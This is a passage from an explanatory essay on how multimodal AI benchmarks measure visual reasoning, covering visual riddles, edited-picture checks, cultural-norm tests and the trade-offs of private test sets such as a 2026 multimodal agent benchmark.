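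Much of the difficulty lies in noticing the clue. When Slobodkin and colleagues told GPT-4o where to look, its multiple-choice score rose to 83%. In another experiment, they gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a written caption instead of the picture. It solved 23% of the riddles with its own captions and 50% with captions by the riddles' designers, while people solved 82%. Slobodkin and colleagues attributed the 27-point difference between the captions to recognition and the remaining 32-point gap to reasoning. The two can't be separated that cleanly, because the designers knew the answers and usually put the clue in the caption, so their captions also worked as hints. With the picture itself, the model scored 40%, only 10 points less than with the designers' captions.

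The most convincing check of whether models used the clue relied on 72 edited pictures. The team changed each picture so that the original answer became wrong, then asked models whether that answer was correct for each version. Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted it for 74% of the original pictures and 14% of the edited ones. LLaVA-1.6-34B accepted it for 93% of the originals and 53% of the edited ones, so it often agreed with a wrong answer. The same kind of edit would work on VCR stills, though someone would have to check that each one looked natural.

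Designers can choose exactly what a synthetic picture contains, but making one takes effort. Five open image generators, given the designers' own prompts, produced a usable picture only 12% of the time. Riddles also differ from most VCR questions, because asking which chair to sit on suggests that something is wrong with one of them, while most of VCR's scenes contain no trick.

Newer tests have moved further from multiple choice or scored it more strictly. *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, on which the best model answered just over half of the questions correctly, has no answer options to exploit. *NormViz* (2026), a test of cultural norms in pictures, uses group accuracy. One small open model, InternVL 2B, got 13.4% of the groups right from the pictures, 19.8% with written descriptions added, and 33.7% from the descriptions alone. The pictures seem to have hurt its performance. A model can therefore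 score low on such a test because of poor vision, even if it could make the inference from words.

### Private test sets

Keeping the questions private stops a model from training on the test itself, which none of these formats does on its own. VCR keeps only its test labels secret, so a system could still exploit the way the benchmark reuses responses.

Artificial Analysis' *Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark* (2026) describes MKA, a recent private test from Google DeepMind. In its 200 tasks, a model works from technical drawings, medical scans and similar files to produce a report, a spreadsheet or a marked-up image. GPT-6 Luna grades the work against about 70 weighted criteria per task. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 57% on the harder criteria, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 54% and Claude Opus 5.5 with 53%.

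The announcement says that the tasks require the visual files. That may be right, but outsiders can't remove the files and see how much of the score remains, as researchers did with VCR and MMMU-Pro. They also can't check for wrong reference answers or test whether the grader favours a certain style. Researchers found nearly all the flaws in VCR described so far because its training and validation data are public. MKA also comes from the company that makes Gemini, which is near the top of the table, so readers have to trust that Gemini's developers had no advantage.

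A private test becomes less secret each time it is used. Testing a commercial model normally means sending the tasks to the company that runs it, and developers can learn a little from every published score about which changes help. A small test is easier to keep private and to replace, but less precise. If a model's scores on individual MKA tasks had a standard deviation of 25 points, its average over 200 tasks would have a standard error of about 1.8, so a 3-point lead could easily be chance. If the test's owners released a random sample of the tasks after each round, others could run blind tests and check the answers, but the owners would then have to write replacements.
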